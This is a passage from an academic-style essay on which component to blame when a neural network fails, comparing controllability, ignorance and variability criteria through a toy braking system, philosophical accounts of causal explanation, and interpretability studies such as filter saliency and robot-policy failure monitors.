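Machine learning makes lack of control seem more important, because developers don't choose most of what a network contains. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) sets two conditions for control, both of which come in degrees. Tracking requires a tool to respond to the standards that scientists in the field accept. Tracing requires at least one scientist to be able to follow how the tool reached its result. For example, a network that detects cancer from irrelevant information in a scan violates the tracking condition, even if its answers are usually right.

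Ratti writes about scientific tools, but the conditions also apply to the car. B meets both, because the team set it for a reason and knows what it does. C meets neither for the team. The detector, A, falls in between, since the team knows it responds to obstacles but may not know how it recognises them. The encoder may be traceable for its supplier but not for the team.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whom Ratti is answering, thinks machine learning pushes people out of the centre of science. People design a network's architecture, but its internal representations are "constructed by the computer, not by humans". One of Ratti's two replies is that the loss of control depends on the goal. Biologists can't turn a large model of cancer genes into an account of how cancer works, but if they only want the model to sort tumours into types, they can check its results against clinical and laboratory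 measures.

The other reply is that people still choose the problem, the data and the measure of success. A developer who trains a classifier has to decide how much a false alarm matters compared with a missed case. For the braking system, that decision could determine how much margin the car has before it fails to brake. On this view, a developer who says that nobody set a learned weight is right, but leaves out the choices that shaped it.

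Lack of control has much less support as a criterion than controllability does. Ratti gives a way to measure how much control people have, but doesn't say we should name the part they control least. Nobody seems to have defended that rule with an argument as detailed as Ross's or with experiments like those on rare and common causes.

The "escaped control" criterion rules out few components inside a network. Training sets nearly every weight, so "nobody specified it" describes almost the whole model. Controllability has a similar problem, because anyone with access to the weights can overwrite any of them. One learned weight can easily satisfy both criteria. Developers can also overwrite a weight without knowing what else the change will affect. To be useful, both criteria have to be defined by reliable control, meaning whether someone can change the component and predict what will happen.

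### Avoiding a failure and reproducing it

In their 2026 research on simulated car crashes, Elimelech, Yaacov and their colleagues give a procedure for finding something to change. They use the framework of actual causality, which concerns what caused a particular past event rather than what generally causes events of that kind. In this framework, researchers represent the event with variables and equations for how they depend on one another, then work out what would have happened if some variables had taken other values. When either of two causes would have been enough, which is called overdetermination, both count as actual causes.

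In the crash studies, each obstacle has a variable that is 1 if the obstacle is on the track and 0 if it is not. An outcome variable is 1 if the car fails in the same way as it originally did. There are two kinds of explanation:

- A sufficient explanation starts from an empty track. It is a set of obstacles that reproduces the original failure when the experimenters put it back, and that contains no smaller set which would do so.
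- A necessary explanation starts from the full scene. It is a set of obstacles whose removal stops the original failure, and that contains no smaller set which would do so.

Elimelech and colleagues looked for sufficient explanations of 32 crashes on tracks with 6 to 15 obstacles. Checking every combination of obstacles guarantees the smallest explanation but takes many simulated drives. Their faster method first estimates each obstacle's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary set that contains it. An obstacle scores 1 if removing it alone prevents the crash, and ½ if one other obstacle must also be removed. The method then tries the obstacles with the highest scores first.

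With 15 obstacles, the typical explanation contained only three of them. The exhaustive search needed a median of 1,152 drives to find it, while the estimate-based method needed 399, including 200 for the estimates. The saving depended on the scene and on how many drives were used for estimates. With 6 obstacles, the exhaustive search needed 64 drives and the estimate-based method needed 237. With 15 obstacles but only 100 drives for the estimates, the estimate-based method needed 1,261.

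Yaacov and colleagues added necessary explanations and tested them on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles in each. Using responsibility to guide the search reduced the average number of drives in every setting, but the reduction was much larger in one setting (447 to 97) than in another (340 to 324).

They then tried to turn each crash into a similar scene that the car could handle. Their method used a third of its budget of 400 drives to find necessary explanations, and the rest to move only the obstacles in them. They compared it with DeCaF, which learns a model of the system from earlier successes and failures, and with random changes to the scene. In the simpler simulator, random changes also avoided the failure every time, so success there is only weak evidence that the explanations help. In the harder one, the method based on necessary explanations had the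 highest success rate in every setting. Its repaired scenes were also closer to the originals in almost every setting. On the straight track with 19 obstacles, for example, the average distance was 0.21, compared with 0.39 for DeCaF and 0.42 for random changes.

This is fairly good evidence that knowing what to change helps people avoid a failure without changing more than they need to. But the experimenters also had to decide what not to change. They kept the shape of the track constant, and Elimelech and colleagues note that it is therefore an implicit part of every explanation. Yaacov and colleagues also chose not to move the obstacle that the car had hit. Removing it would always prevent that crash, but they didn't consider this an interesting explanation.

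Both studies also left the neural controller unchanged, so their explanations cite obstacles and never a fault in the network. Someone laying out a test track controls the obstacles, while someone designing a car for public roads controls the network but not the obstacles. The same explanation therefore identifies something the track builder can change and the car designer can't control.

When we apply these definitions inside a network, the sufficient explanation depends on where we start. With an empty track, the car succeeds because it has nothing to hit, but a network with all its components removed doesn't work. If we set all four components of the braking system to 0, the sum is 0 and the car doesn't brake. We don't have to put any component back to reproduce the failure, so the sufficient explanation is empty. If we start from the normal input instead, lowering the detector to 0.5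 is enough to reproduce the failure.

### A patch in place of the fault

One worry about controllability is that people will blame whatever is convenient to adjust. The team could reset B, see the two known kinds of failure stop, and agree that the bias was the cause, even though the detector still misses pedestrians.

Dray gives an example of control without understanding. Florence Nightingale could have discovered that dirt causes disease, without knowing about germs, by cleaning hospitals and seeing the disease rate fall, then rise again when the cleaning lapsed. Dray accepts that this would have been a genuine causal discovery, but calls it a practical connection that might explain very little. The best place to intervene is also not always the cause that people name. Measles vaccines, as Ross notes, act on immune cells and do nothing to limit exposure to the virus, but doctors still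 say that the virus causes measles.

Ross's tests catch many patches, since a patch often works only in some cases or conditions. In the table, for example, resetting B fails at night. But a patch could pass all of the tests. Suppose the team added a radar that reliably stopped the car for any pedestrian, in any weather, and never for a reflection. The lack of a radar would then have specific, probable and stable control over the failure, even though the detector would be no better than before. Tests of control don't provide a standard for what the detector itself should do, and we need one to say that the detector is at fault.

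A patch may be all that a team in a hurry needs, but it doesn't identify what is wrong with the model. Whether localising a failure helps anyone edit a real model is a separate, empirical question.

### The part that somebody chose

Lack of control, as a criterion, has the opposite weakness because it can excuse people too easily. The team couldn't retrain the encoder, but somebody on the team presumably decided to buy it, accepted that it would be frozen, and gave it a role in deciding when to brake. Similarly, the driver who had no control over the ice still chose how fast to drive on it.

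In both cases, the part that escaped control at the time of the failure depended on something people had controlled earlier. A defender of the criterion can rightly reply that naming a cause is different from assigning blame, but the two are easy to confuse in practice, as Dray's two historians show. An incident report that named only the encoder could be correct about the encoder and still omit that the team could have tested it on pedestrians before installing it.

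## Should we name the part we did not know about?

People usually ask why something happened because they don't know something, and a good answer supplies it. Under the ignorance criterion, the component that explains a failure is therefore the one whose state or role the asker did not know. For example, an incident report that attributes a failure to the encoder is of little use to readers who already know everything in it about the encoder.

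Different people need different explanations of the same failure. The designer of the braking system's detector, A, knows how it works but not what it did that day, and so would learn something from hearing that it fell to 0.5. An inspector who has read the logs already knows that and would learn more from hearing about the suppressing head, C. A passenger who assumed that the car always stops for people may only need to hear that the car relies on a detector that sometimes misses them.

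The philosopher N. R. Hanson described a fatal carriage accident that a physician attributes to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to faulty brakes and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard argue that the audience matters more here than the speaker's profession. If the physician had seen the accident, and a court wanted to know whether the driver was distracted, an answer about internal injuries would not help the court.

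### Making a failure less surprising

*A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations* (Gärdenfors, 1980) argues that we can judge an explanation only relative to what the asker knows. The asker must be certain that the event happened but uncertain whether the explanation is true. The explanation must also make the event less surprising, meaning that an asker who did not yet know about the event would think it more probable after learning the explanation.

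Suppose an engineer knows that A was 0.5, B was −0.8 and D was 0.6. These add up to 0.3, so the car should have braked unless something else went wrong. The engineer can think of two possibilities, that C was −0.5 instead of 0 or that a cable between the computer and the brakes broke. If these were independent and each had a 0.1 chance, the engineer would have put the chance of failure at 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Learning that C was −0.5 would have raised it to 1, so C's state counts as an explanation. The detector's fall does not, because the engineer already knew about it.

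But many things make an event less surprising without causing it. A falling barometer makes rain more probable but doesn't explain the rain. Gärdenfors's later *An epistemic analysis of explanations and causal beliefs* adds a separate analysis of causes, in which people imagine not believing in the cause while keeping their beliefs about everything before it. That may help with the barometer, if the asker already believes that the air pressure fell first. In *Artificial explanations*, Páez (2009) objects more broadly that the account fits neither how philosophers have understood explanation nor how scientists explain things.

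### Explanation across possible situations

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the idea that explanation depends on knowledge but require the explanation to be a cause. They start with the set of situations that the asker considers possible. A fact explains an event, relative to that set, if it meets four conditions:

- The event happens in every situation in the set.
- In every situation in which the fact is true, it is a cause of the event.
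- The fact contains nothing superfluous.
- The fact is true in some of the situations and false in others, so the asker doesn't already know it.

The engineer knows A, B and D, and considers three situations possible:

| C | Cable | Would the car have braked with C at 0? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | intact | yes |
| 0 | broken | no |
| −0.5 | broken | no, but it would have if the cable had also been intact |

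"C was −0.5" meets all four conditions. It is a cause even in the last situation, because Halpern and Pearl count both causes when either would have been enough. "The cable was broken" also meets all four conditions. The basic definition doesn't require an explanation to be true, but Halpern and Pearl note that this requirement is easy to add. Adding it would leave only "C was −0.5", because the cable was intact in the original failure.

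Suppose the engineer has ruled out the cable. C must then have been −0.5, because at 0 the car would have braked. Only one situation remains, so the fourth condition fails and nothing counts as an explanation of the failure, because the engineer has already worked out the answer. If C could instead have been −0.4, −0.5 or −0.9, its exact strength would still count as an explanation, but the fact that it suppressed braking would not.

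The fourth condition also rules out "the network has weights" as an answer, because it is true in every situation that someone asking about a network considers. But if the asker had even a tiny doubt about it, the condition would no longer rule it out, and the same goes for oxygen as an explanation of a forest fire. Halpern and Pearl therefore also measure an explanation's power, which is how probable it would have seemed beforehand that the explanation would cause the event, given that the explanation is true. Oxygen scores very low because most places with oxygen never catch fire. Having weights would score low too, at least for a network that usually works.

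### Choosing what to tell someone

Halpern and Pearl stipulate that an explanation must be something the asker doesn't know. Harding and colleagues try to show why speakers would normally follow this rule without anyone imposing it. In their model, a listener has asked why an event happened and gives a probability to each situation that might be the real one. The conversation then has four steps:

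1. The speaker says that the event happened because of some cause. A literal-minded listener rules out every situation in which that was not a cause and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest.
2. This listener chooses an action, favouring those with a higher expected reward.
3. The speaker, who knows the real situation, predicts all this and picks the explanation that will lead to the best result, after subtracting a cost for explanations that are long or hard to follow.
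4. A more thoughtful listener asks in which situations the speaker would have chosen these words, and updates on that as well.

The goodness of an explanation is the reward this thoughtful listener can expect after hearing it, minus the reward they could expect without it. The score is 0 if the explanation doesn't change the expected reward and negative if it lowers it.

Speakers often don't know what the listener wants to do. For such cases, the model uses a general test called the manipulation game. The listener picks one variable to change, and new circumstances are drawn according to their usual probabilities. The listener scores a point whenever changing that variable would change whether the event happens.

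We can play this game in the clear-weather city, where the detector drops on one input in ten, nine cars in ten have the −0.8 bias, and the car fails only if both are true. Picking the detector scores whenever the car has the bias, so it averages 0.9. Picking the bias scores only when the detector has dropped, so it averages 0.1, and the speaker should name the detector. If either fault were enough to cause a failure, changing one would help only when the other was absent. The detector would then average 0.1 and the bias 0.9, so the speaker should name the bias. This matches the earlier experiments, where people preferred the rare cause when both were needed and the common cause when either was enough.

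A preference for naming unknown causes follows from the model in a similar way. A thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, who lives nearby, asks why. He knows about the thatch and the drought but not whether either causes fires. The fire needed both. Bob may be deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof or whether to move somewhere wetter. If the speaker thinks these two decisions are equally likely, naming the roof is as useful as naming the drought. But if Bob already knows that the drought was a cause, only naming the roof can help him decide better.

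The effect is weaker than it sounds. With the payoffs in the example, a perfectly rational Bob would replace his roof even without the explanation. The explanation helps only because the model allows for listeners who sometimes choose the worse option, but do so less often when they are surer of the facts.

The model also allows exceptions that Halpern and Pearl's fourth condition rules out. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause but wonders whether Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. Alice has time to name only one cause, and says "because you were late". If the birthday had mattered, she would have named it instead, since Bob didn't know whether it was a cause. Bob can therefore infer that he needn't apologise for the birthday, even though Alice named only a cause he already knew. Similarly, an engineer who knows that the detector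 fell may wonder whether the encoder's output changed too, and could infer from the answer "it was the detector" that it hadn't.

An explanation therefore has to tell the listener something new, but it can name a component the listener already knew about. This changes the ignorance criterion, which was supposed to select a component.

### What people hear in an explanation

*Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) tested whether listeners draw conclusions that go beyond a speaker's words. Some versions of the experiments used the motion-detector story, in which one of the two people who enter the room was supposed to stay away. Others used balls and blockers like those in Gerstenberg and Icard's animations, and one blocker stopped far more balls than the other. A fictional observer called Ben saw both events and named one as the cause of the outcome.

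In the first experiment, 154 participants knew whether the outcome required both events or just one, but not which event was abnormal. They rated which event Ben had named as the cause, from 0 (certainly the normal one) to 100 (certainly the abnormal one). Participants strongly favored the abnormal event when the outcome required both events (an average of 84.6) and weakly favored the normal event when either was enough (41.4).

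The second experiment reversed the task. Its 143 participants knew which event was abnormal and had to work out whether the outcome required both events. On a scale where 100 meant it certainly did, their ratings averaged 74.1 if Ben had named the abnormal event and 27.3 if he had named the normal one.

We can compare these answers with what participants said when they were in Ben's place. When the outcome required both events, 87% of them chose the abnormal one as the explanation, compared with 33% when either was enough. By Bayes' rule, a listener who starts out undecided and hears the abnormal event named should give a probability of 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33), or about 0.73, that both were required, which is very close to the average answer. For the normal event, the same calculation gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16. Kirfel and colleagues instead give a prediction of 0.275, which would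 be close to the average answer. Participants were therefore more cautious here than they needed to be. They also had only two possibilities to choose between, which makes the task much easier than most real conversations.

In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024) studied how people give explanations. They had 590 people play a game with an imaginary teammate. A blue switch came on 80% of the time and an orange one 20% of the time, and in some versions the team needed both to win a point. The teammate saw both switches come on and knew the rules but not the odds. Before choosing one switch to improve for the next round, the teammate asked why the team had won.

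Participants could name either switch or answer that both explanations were equally good. Their choices depended on what the teammate could do next and on whether the aim was to win points or avoid losing them. The best model assumed that people balanced usefulness, which favored naming the more useful switch, against accuracy, which favored not singling out one of two genuine causes. Its predictions correlated at 0.81 with people's choices, compared with 0.61 for usefulness alone and 0.47 for accuracy alone. The teammate already knew that both switches had come on, so naming one was useful only as a hint about what to do.

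Scoring an explanation by what the listener can do with it also works for directions. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) collected 1,200 messages telling a partner how to find treasure on a map. A language model turned each message into a plan, and a simulated agent tried to follow it. People who received a message took about 8 fewer steps on average than people without one, and messages that had worked better for the agent shortened the route more. This is good evidence for the scoring method, but it doesn't show which cause to cite, because directions don't name causes.

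### Where the criterion gives no guidance

If an explanation has to be something the asker doesn't know, it stops being an explanation once they learn it. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, an engineer who discovers that C was −0.5 can no longer use it to explain the failure. Halpern and Pearl reply that C still explains the failure relative to what the engineer knew before. That is a reasonable way to understand "Aha, that explains it!", but it means that a complete explanation must include whose knowledge it is relative to, and when. An incident report has many readers, and some of them will read it years later.

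At the other extreme, someone may know how the braking system adds up its inputs but know none of the four values. Naming the unknown part then doesn't help them choose, because all four are unknown and causally relevant. If the components can vary freely, all four pass Halpern and Pearl's conditions. The manipulation game can still rank them, but the ranking depends on how much control each gives and how often the others vary, rather than on what the person doesn't know. Nearly everyone is in this position with a real network, because nobody knows what most of the components do.

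The criterion also suits a speaker better than an investigator. Harding and colleagues assume in their examples that the speaker knows the whole causal situation and only has to decide what to mention. A team with a failing network often has nobody to ask who already knows the cause. Harding and colleagues suggest that people who investigate alone are trying to learn enough to answer a hypothetical listener with similar goals. This may be what it means to look for an explanation, but it doesn't tell the team which component to examine first.

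### Ignorance of state, role and existence

The team could be ignorant about the suppressing head in three ways, and each calls for different work.

| What the team doesn't know about C | What it does know | How it could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Its state | C exists and can suppress braking | Read C's output on the failing input |
| Its role | C's output was −0.5 | Set C to 0 and see whether the car brakes |
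| Its existence | A, B and D add up to 0.3, yet the car didn't brake | Search for other parts that affect braking |

An example that Halpern and Pearl take from Gärdenfors shows the difference between state and role. Mr Johansson has lung cancer. Someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer, but not where he worked, needs to hear that he worked with asbestos, while someone who knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes lung cancer. Halpern and Pearl extend their definition so that an explanation can include causal information as well as a fact. But as written, the extended definition still requires the asker not to know the fact, so it excludes the person who already knew about the job. Harding and colleagues' model covers this case, since Bob knew about the thatch and the drought but not their effect.

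Not knowing that a component exists is harder to formalise. Harding and colleagues assume that the listener already knows which variables there are, though they acknowledge that explanations are often most useful when they introduce new ones. Their model therefore doesn't cover a team that has never heard of C, and that team's ignorance was the original reason for naming C under this criterion.

Interpretability work mainly reduces our ignorance of which components exist and what role they play. Anyone with full access to a network can read the value of every weight and neuron without a special method, though users and outside inspectors may lack that access. Ablation and activation patching help establish a component's role by showing how the output changes when researchers alter the component. The network's code doesn't list features or circuits, so researchers have to search for them to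 learn which ones exist, and they can read a feature's state only after finding it. Auditors looking for a hidden objective may likewise not know whether one exists.

Finding a new part can also give people a name instead of an explanation. Halpern and Pearl describe a television with sound but no picture. The owner knows that the picture tube might be faulty, but also that the picture sometimes disappears for reasons nobody can identify. Under the formal definition, adding a variable for those reasons can create an explanation where there was none. Halpern and Pearl compare this to people introducing gods to explain mysterious events, and to doctors naming clusters of symptoms. If the team found C and called it the "hesitation head", they would learn from the name only that the car had hesitated. They would learn more by setting C to 0 on the failing input and watching the car brake.

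## Should we name the part that varies between failure and success?

A useful explanation of a house fire mentions something that was different on the day of the fire, such as a dropped cigarette. The fire also needed oxygen, but there was just as much of it in the room on the days when the house didn't burn, so mentioning it doesn't explain why the house burned that day.

The variability criterion applies the same reasoning to networks, which is why it selected the detector, A, in the braking system.

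### Why constant factors drop out

Cheng and Novick express the idea as a formula:

contrast of a factor = (how often the effect occurs with the factor) − (how often it occurs without the factor)

People work out this contrast over a focal set, which is the set of cases implied by the question. Someone who asks why a forest caught fire is comparing that day with other days in the forest. Fires are more frequent on days with lightning, so lightning has a positive contrast. Oxygen's contrast is undefined, because there are no days without oxygen on which to measure how often fires occur. Oxygen still makes a difference in other sets of cases, such as sealed chambers, so Cheng and Novick call it an enabling condition. The stones on the forest floor make no difference in any set, so they are irrelevant.

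The philosopher Germund Hesslow had already proposed something similar in "The Problem of Causal Selection" (1988). He held that we always explain a difference between one object and a reference class of other objects, and that we select as the cause whatever accounts for that difference. Cheng and Novick's version also covers causes that only make an effect more likely, such as lightning, which doesn't always start a fire.

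Suppose the braking team has records of ten drives towards a pedestrian, and the detector, A, fell to 0.5 on only one of them. The car failed to brake on that drive and braked on the other nine. The contrast of A's fall is 1/1 − 0/9 = 1. The bias, B, was −0.8 on all ten drives, so it has no contrast, and neither do C and D.

A factor can also have a high contrast without being a cause. If rain makes the detector drop, the car will fail more often when its wipers are on. To check for this, Cheng and Novick mention computing the contrast separately for cases with and without an earlier factor, such as rain. If the wipers make no difference among rainy drives or among dry ones, they aren't the cause.

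### Gardens and cornfields

Cheng and Novick's first experiment tested whether people identify causes by what varies or by what the asker doesn't know. They told 76 students about Joan, whose plants grow well while some of her neighbours' plants shrivel. In one version Joan's mother asks why, and in the other the question comes from a visiting alien who knows very little about plants. The students first answered in their own words, then classified each factor as a cause, a mere condition or neither.

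| Students who | Alien asks | Mother asks |
|---|---|---|
| mentioned watering | 66% | 32% |
| mentioned sunlight | 26% | 5% |
| classified watering as a cause | 90% | 90% |
| classified sunlight as a cause | 18% | 21% |

All the students agreed that plants need both water and sunlight. But sunlight was the same in every garden, and most students called it a condition rather than a cause, even when answering an alien who had never heard of sunlight. The asker's knowledge changed what the students said but not what they considered the cause. This supports the view that the ignorance criterion suits speakers better than investigators.

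The second experiment, with 78 students, changed which factor varied. In one story, a farmer's cornfields got the same sun and water but had different soil. In the other, a garden had the same soil and water throughout, but dandelions grew only in the sunny parts. About 90% of students called nutrients a cause of the corn's growth, while 7% called them a cause of the dandelions' growth. For sunlight, the figures were 12% for the corn and 93% for the dandelions.

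Students' answers barely depended on how common the varying factor was. They called rich soil a cause 91% of the time when four of the five fields had it, and 89% when only one did. This may not conflict with later experiments in which people preferred rare causes when the outcome required two events, because each story given to the students had only one varying factor, so they could not use rarity to choose between several. People may first set aside whatever is constant and then use rarity to choose among the remaining factors.

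These percentages exclude the 11% to 17% of students whose answers showed they were comparing cases other than the ones the experimenters intended. Including them lowered the percentages but didn't change the pattern. The students had also just read an example of the difference between a cause and a condition, so the experiments show how people apply the distinction after someone has pointed it out.

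### Actual difference makers

Biologists often say that a gene causes a trait and treat the rest of the cell as background, although the trait needs both. In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) defends this practice against the charge that it only reflects a bias towards genes. Many factors would change the trait if they changed, and Waters calls these potential difference makers. The actual difference makers are those among them that do vary in the population and account for its differences in the trait. In classic experiments on fruit flies, many factors could have altered eye colour, but only one gene varied among the flies.

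Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, accepts that the facts settle which factors vary once someone has chosen a population, but argues that this choice partly determines the cause. For example, the lack of a certain protein might also have changed a fly's eye colour, but no fly in the experiment lacked it, so the choice of flies ruled out the protein as a cause. Waters had replied to a similar objection by saying that it "conflates the identification of a cause with the specification of an effect".

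Northcott's argument is stronger, at least for network failures. When the braking team compares only drives by cars with the same bias, it has already ruled out B, whatever effect it wants to explain.

### Shares of variance

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave a related warning in "The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" (1974). Statisticians can divide the variance of a trait in a population between genes and environment. Lewontin argued that the result describes one population with its particular mix of genes and environments, and generally doesn't tell us how much genes or environment contributed to any individual's trait. If two people lay bricks, we can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each built.

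The braking system works like the second wall. In the clear-weather city, the chance of a detector drop is 0.1 and the chance of a −0.8 bias is 0.9. Suppose the other cars have a bias of −0.5, so they brake even when the detector drops. If we score each failure as 1 and each success as 0, the average is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the variance is 0.09 × 0.91 = 0.0819. The failure rate is 0.9 when the detector drops and 0 when it doesn't. That difference alone produces a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.0729, or 89% of the total. The same method gives the other shares:

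| Drives compared | Share from A | Share from B | Share from the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car with the −0.8 bias, in changing weather | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear-weather city | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| Detector drops on half the inputs, half the cars have the −0.8 bias | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Foggy city (the two chances swapped) | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Many cars, detector always at 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

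C and D have a share of 0% in every row because they never vary. Yet every failure in the table has the same four numbers as the original failure, for which all four components were equally necessary. The 89% in the second row therefore means that the detector's state is a good predictor of which drives will fail in this city, not that the detector contributed 89% of the cause.

### Dials and switches

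Often more than one factor varies, so Waters adds a second property, fine-grained specificity. A cause is specific in this sense if it can take many values and each produces a different value of the effect, as with a volume dial but not an on/off switch. DNA is a specific cause of RNA because different DNA sequences produce different RNA sequences.

Farrell (2025), in *Causal selection in context*, argues that these two properties don't explain which causes biologists select. Huntington's disease is a standard example of a genetic disease, but the mutation that causes it works like a switch. Tadpoles change size in small steps as the number of predators increases, so predators are a specific cause that isn't genetic.

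Farrell's strongest example is phenylketonuria, an inherited disease in which the body can't break down phenylalanine, a substance in food. The severity of the symptoms depends finely on how much phenylalanine patients eat, and much less finely on which mutation they have. Doctors still say that the disease is genetic. Waters might reply that doctors are comparing people who have the disease with people who don't, and that both groups normally eat phenylalanine, so the gene is what varies between them. The reply is fair, but it depends on picking the comparison that gives the right answer.

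Farrell also disputes Ross's view that scientists first set their aims and the facts then determine which causes serve those aims. Scientists' aims depend partly on which causes their tools can reach. Good tools for manipulating genes encourage scientists to ask questions they can answer by citing genes, and successful answers encourage more research of the same kind. Philosophers who survey successful explanations to find out what makes a good cause are therefore using a biased sample. Farrell concludes that the success of the focus on genes doesn't prove that genes have some special explanatory property, but doesn't conclude that the focus is unjustified.

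Interpretability research could have a similar bias, because activations are easy to record. A researcher who only compares one model's activations on different inputs will never find that a weight varied, even if a badly trained weight is the reason for the failure. Specificity doesn't help us choose between components in the braking system either. All four components change the sum in equally fine steps, and none finely controls the outcome, since the car either brakes or doesn't.

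### Weights that matter unusually much

*Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Shu and colleagues, 2022) applies the criterion to weights. The weights are the same for every image, but the effect of changing them varies. For each image, the method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight, which is how quickly the network's error would change with a slight adjustment to that weight. A filter is a small group of weights that responds to a pattern such as an edge or a texture, and its saliency is the average size of its weights' gradients.

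The filters with the highest saliency are mostly in the early layers, which matter for almost every image. To find filters that matter unusually much for one image, Levin and colleagues standardise the scores:

standardised saliency = (saliency on this image − average saliency) / standard deviation

Suppose one filter has a saliency of 0.40 on a misclassified image, with an average of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so its standardised saliency is 0.4. A second filter has a saliency of only 0.10, but its average is 0.04 and its standard deviation is 0.01, so its standardised saliency is 6 and the method selects it instead. The raw gradient is closer to the controllability criterion, because it measures what would happen if someone changed the weights, and standardising it adds variability as a second criterion.

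The comparison class here is the whole validation set, which contains images the network didn't train on. It includes other misclassified images as well as correctly classified ones. If a filter is involved in many errors, those errors raise its average, so it looks less unusual in each of them.

Levin and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, an image classifier, by switching off the filters it selected for each misclassified image. Switching off the top 100 reduced the network's confidence in its wrong answer by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. They corrected the most images, about 12%, by switching off around 30 filters, beyond which the damage began to outweigh the benefit.

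They also adjusted the selected filters with a single training step on one misclassified image at a time. Adjusting 150 filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected as many of these images as adjusting the whole network. It also corrected more errors on similar images from a separate dataset than adjusting random filters did. These tests are good evidence that the method finds filters that matter for a particular error, but weaker evidence that those filters are faulty, since most images stayed misclassified when the filters were turned off.

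### How far a robot drifts from its successes

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, compare failures directly with successes. The policies they study are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Their method, MIND, first uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the policy's activations down into features, only a few of which are on at once. MIND names a feature after a concept, such as "gripper closing next", if the concept is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is on, and if this also holds on new attempts at the task.

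For each named feature, a monitor records five numbers at every step. They cover whether the feature is on, how often it was on over three lengths of recent time, and how often it switched on or off. The monitor multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a failure score. Ahmed and colleagues then split the score as follows:

s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here s is the current score and s̄ is the score of an average successful step. Each zⱼ is one of the recorded numbers, z̄ⱼ is its average over successful steps, and wⱼ is its weight. A number contributes more the further it is from its average and the larger its weight. If it equals its average, it contributes nothing, however large its weight.

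To apply the formula to the braking system, we use the negative of the sum as the failure score, so every weight is −1. On the failing input, A contributes −1 × (0.5 − 1.0) = 0.5, and B, C and D contribute 0. The score rises from −0.3 to 0.2, and A accounts for the whole increase.

In one experiment, a simulated robot failed to put a black bowl on a plate. The largest contribution, 32%, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary step. Something that is constant across successes can therefore explain a failure if it is missing from that failure. Another 30% came from the decision to close the gripper, while no feature for having grasped the bowl ever became active.

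Ahmed and colleagues scored the monitor by the probability that it rates a failed attempt higher than a successful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On three sets of simulated tasks with a policy called OpenVLA, the monitor limited to named features scored 1.00, 0.89 and 0.92, while one that used all the activations scored 1.00, 0.91 and 0.92. Limiting the monitor to named features therefore lowered its scores very little. On two tasks with a physical robot, the named features scored only 0.70 and 0.60, and these estimates are too uncertain to distinguish from guessing. One reason is that the operator stopped failing attempts about two seconds after they went wrong, which left little of each failure to detect.

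Identifying the type of failure was much harder. A language model wrote a short diagnosis from the monitor's record, but it chose the right category for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A simple rule using the same record got 16 right. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their list of concepts. Even so, the results show that a monitor can detect drift without identifying what went wrong.

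The formula also explains the monitor's score, not the robot's behaviour, so they tested separately whether the features affect movement. In OpenVLA, forcing a single feature on moved the arm in the direction the feature was named for in 12 of 14 movement concepts. For those 12, the share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%.

In another policy, π0.5, one feature was reliably active during movement in a particular direction, but forcing it on reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. An engineer who saw that this feature was unusually active before a failure could easily misjudge its effect.

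### Flaws present in every run

Both methods subtract an average, so they leave out whatever is the same in every run. This helps when a system usually works and occasionally fails, but it is a serious weakness when the system has a constant flaw.

In the clear-weather city, only cars with the −0.8 bias fail. If half the cars have it, cars fail on 5% of drives, and B accounts for about 5% of the variance. If nine in ten have it, cars fail on 9% of drives, and B's share falls to 1%. If every car has it, cars fail on 10% of drives, and B's share is 0%. As the flaw spreads, it causes more failures but counts for less under the criterion.

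This matters most for systematic failures, in which a network keeps getting the same kind of case wrong. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues look for visual features that predict which images a classifier will get wrong. These features come from a separate network, so they describe the images and aren't components of the failing classifier. The classifier misclassified 31% of purses overall and 42% of those in which a buckle feature was weak. Those figures and the share of errors in that group imply that it got about 21% of the other purses wrong. The weak buckle feature helps explain why some purses are harder than others, but not errors caused by a problem that affects all purses equally.

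We could instead compare the network with one in which the flaw differs, such as an earlier version or a copy trained on different data. But the braking team could do this only if it already suspected the bias or happened to have a car with a different one.

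## Which criterion does each localisation method apply?

Engineers who localise a failure seldom state their criterion. It usually follows from what they choose to compare the failing network with, a choice that can look like a minor technical setting.

Most methods build on one calculation. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal interpretability, call it the indirect effect:

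indirect effect of z = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is a component and m is some measure of the output. The first term comes from an ordinary run, in which z takes its natural value z₁, and the second from a run in which the experimenter sets z to z₂. The input and the way the other components compute their outputs stay the same. The formula doesn't specify how to choose z₂, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

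### The replacement value

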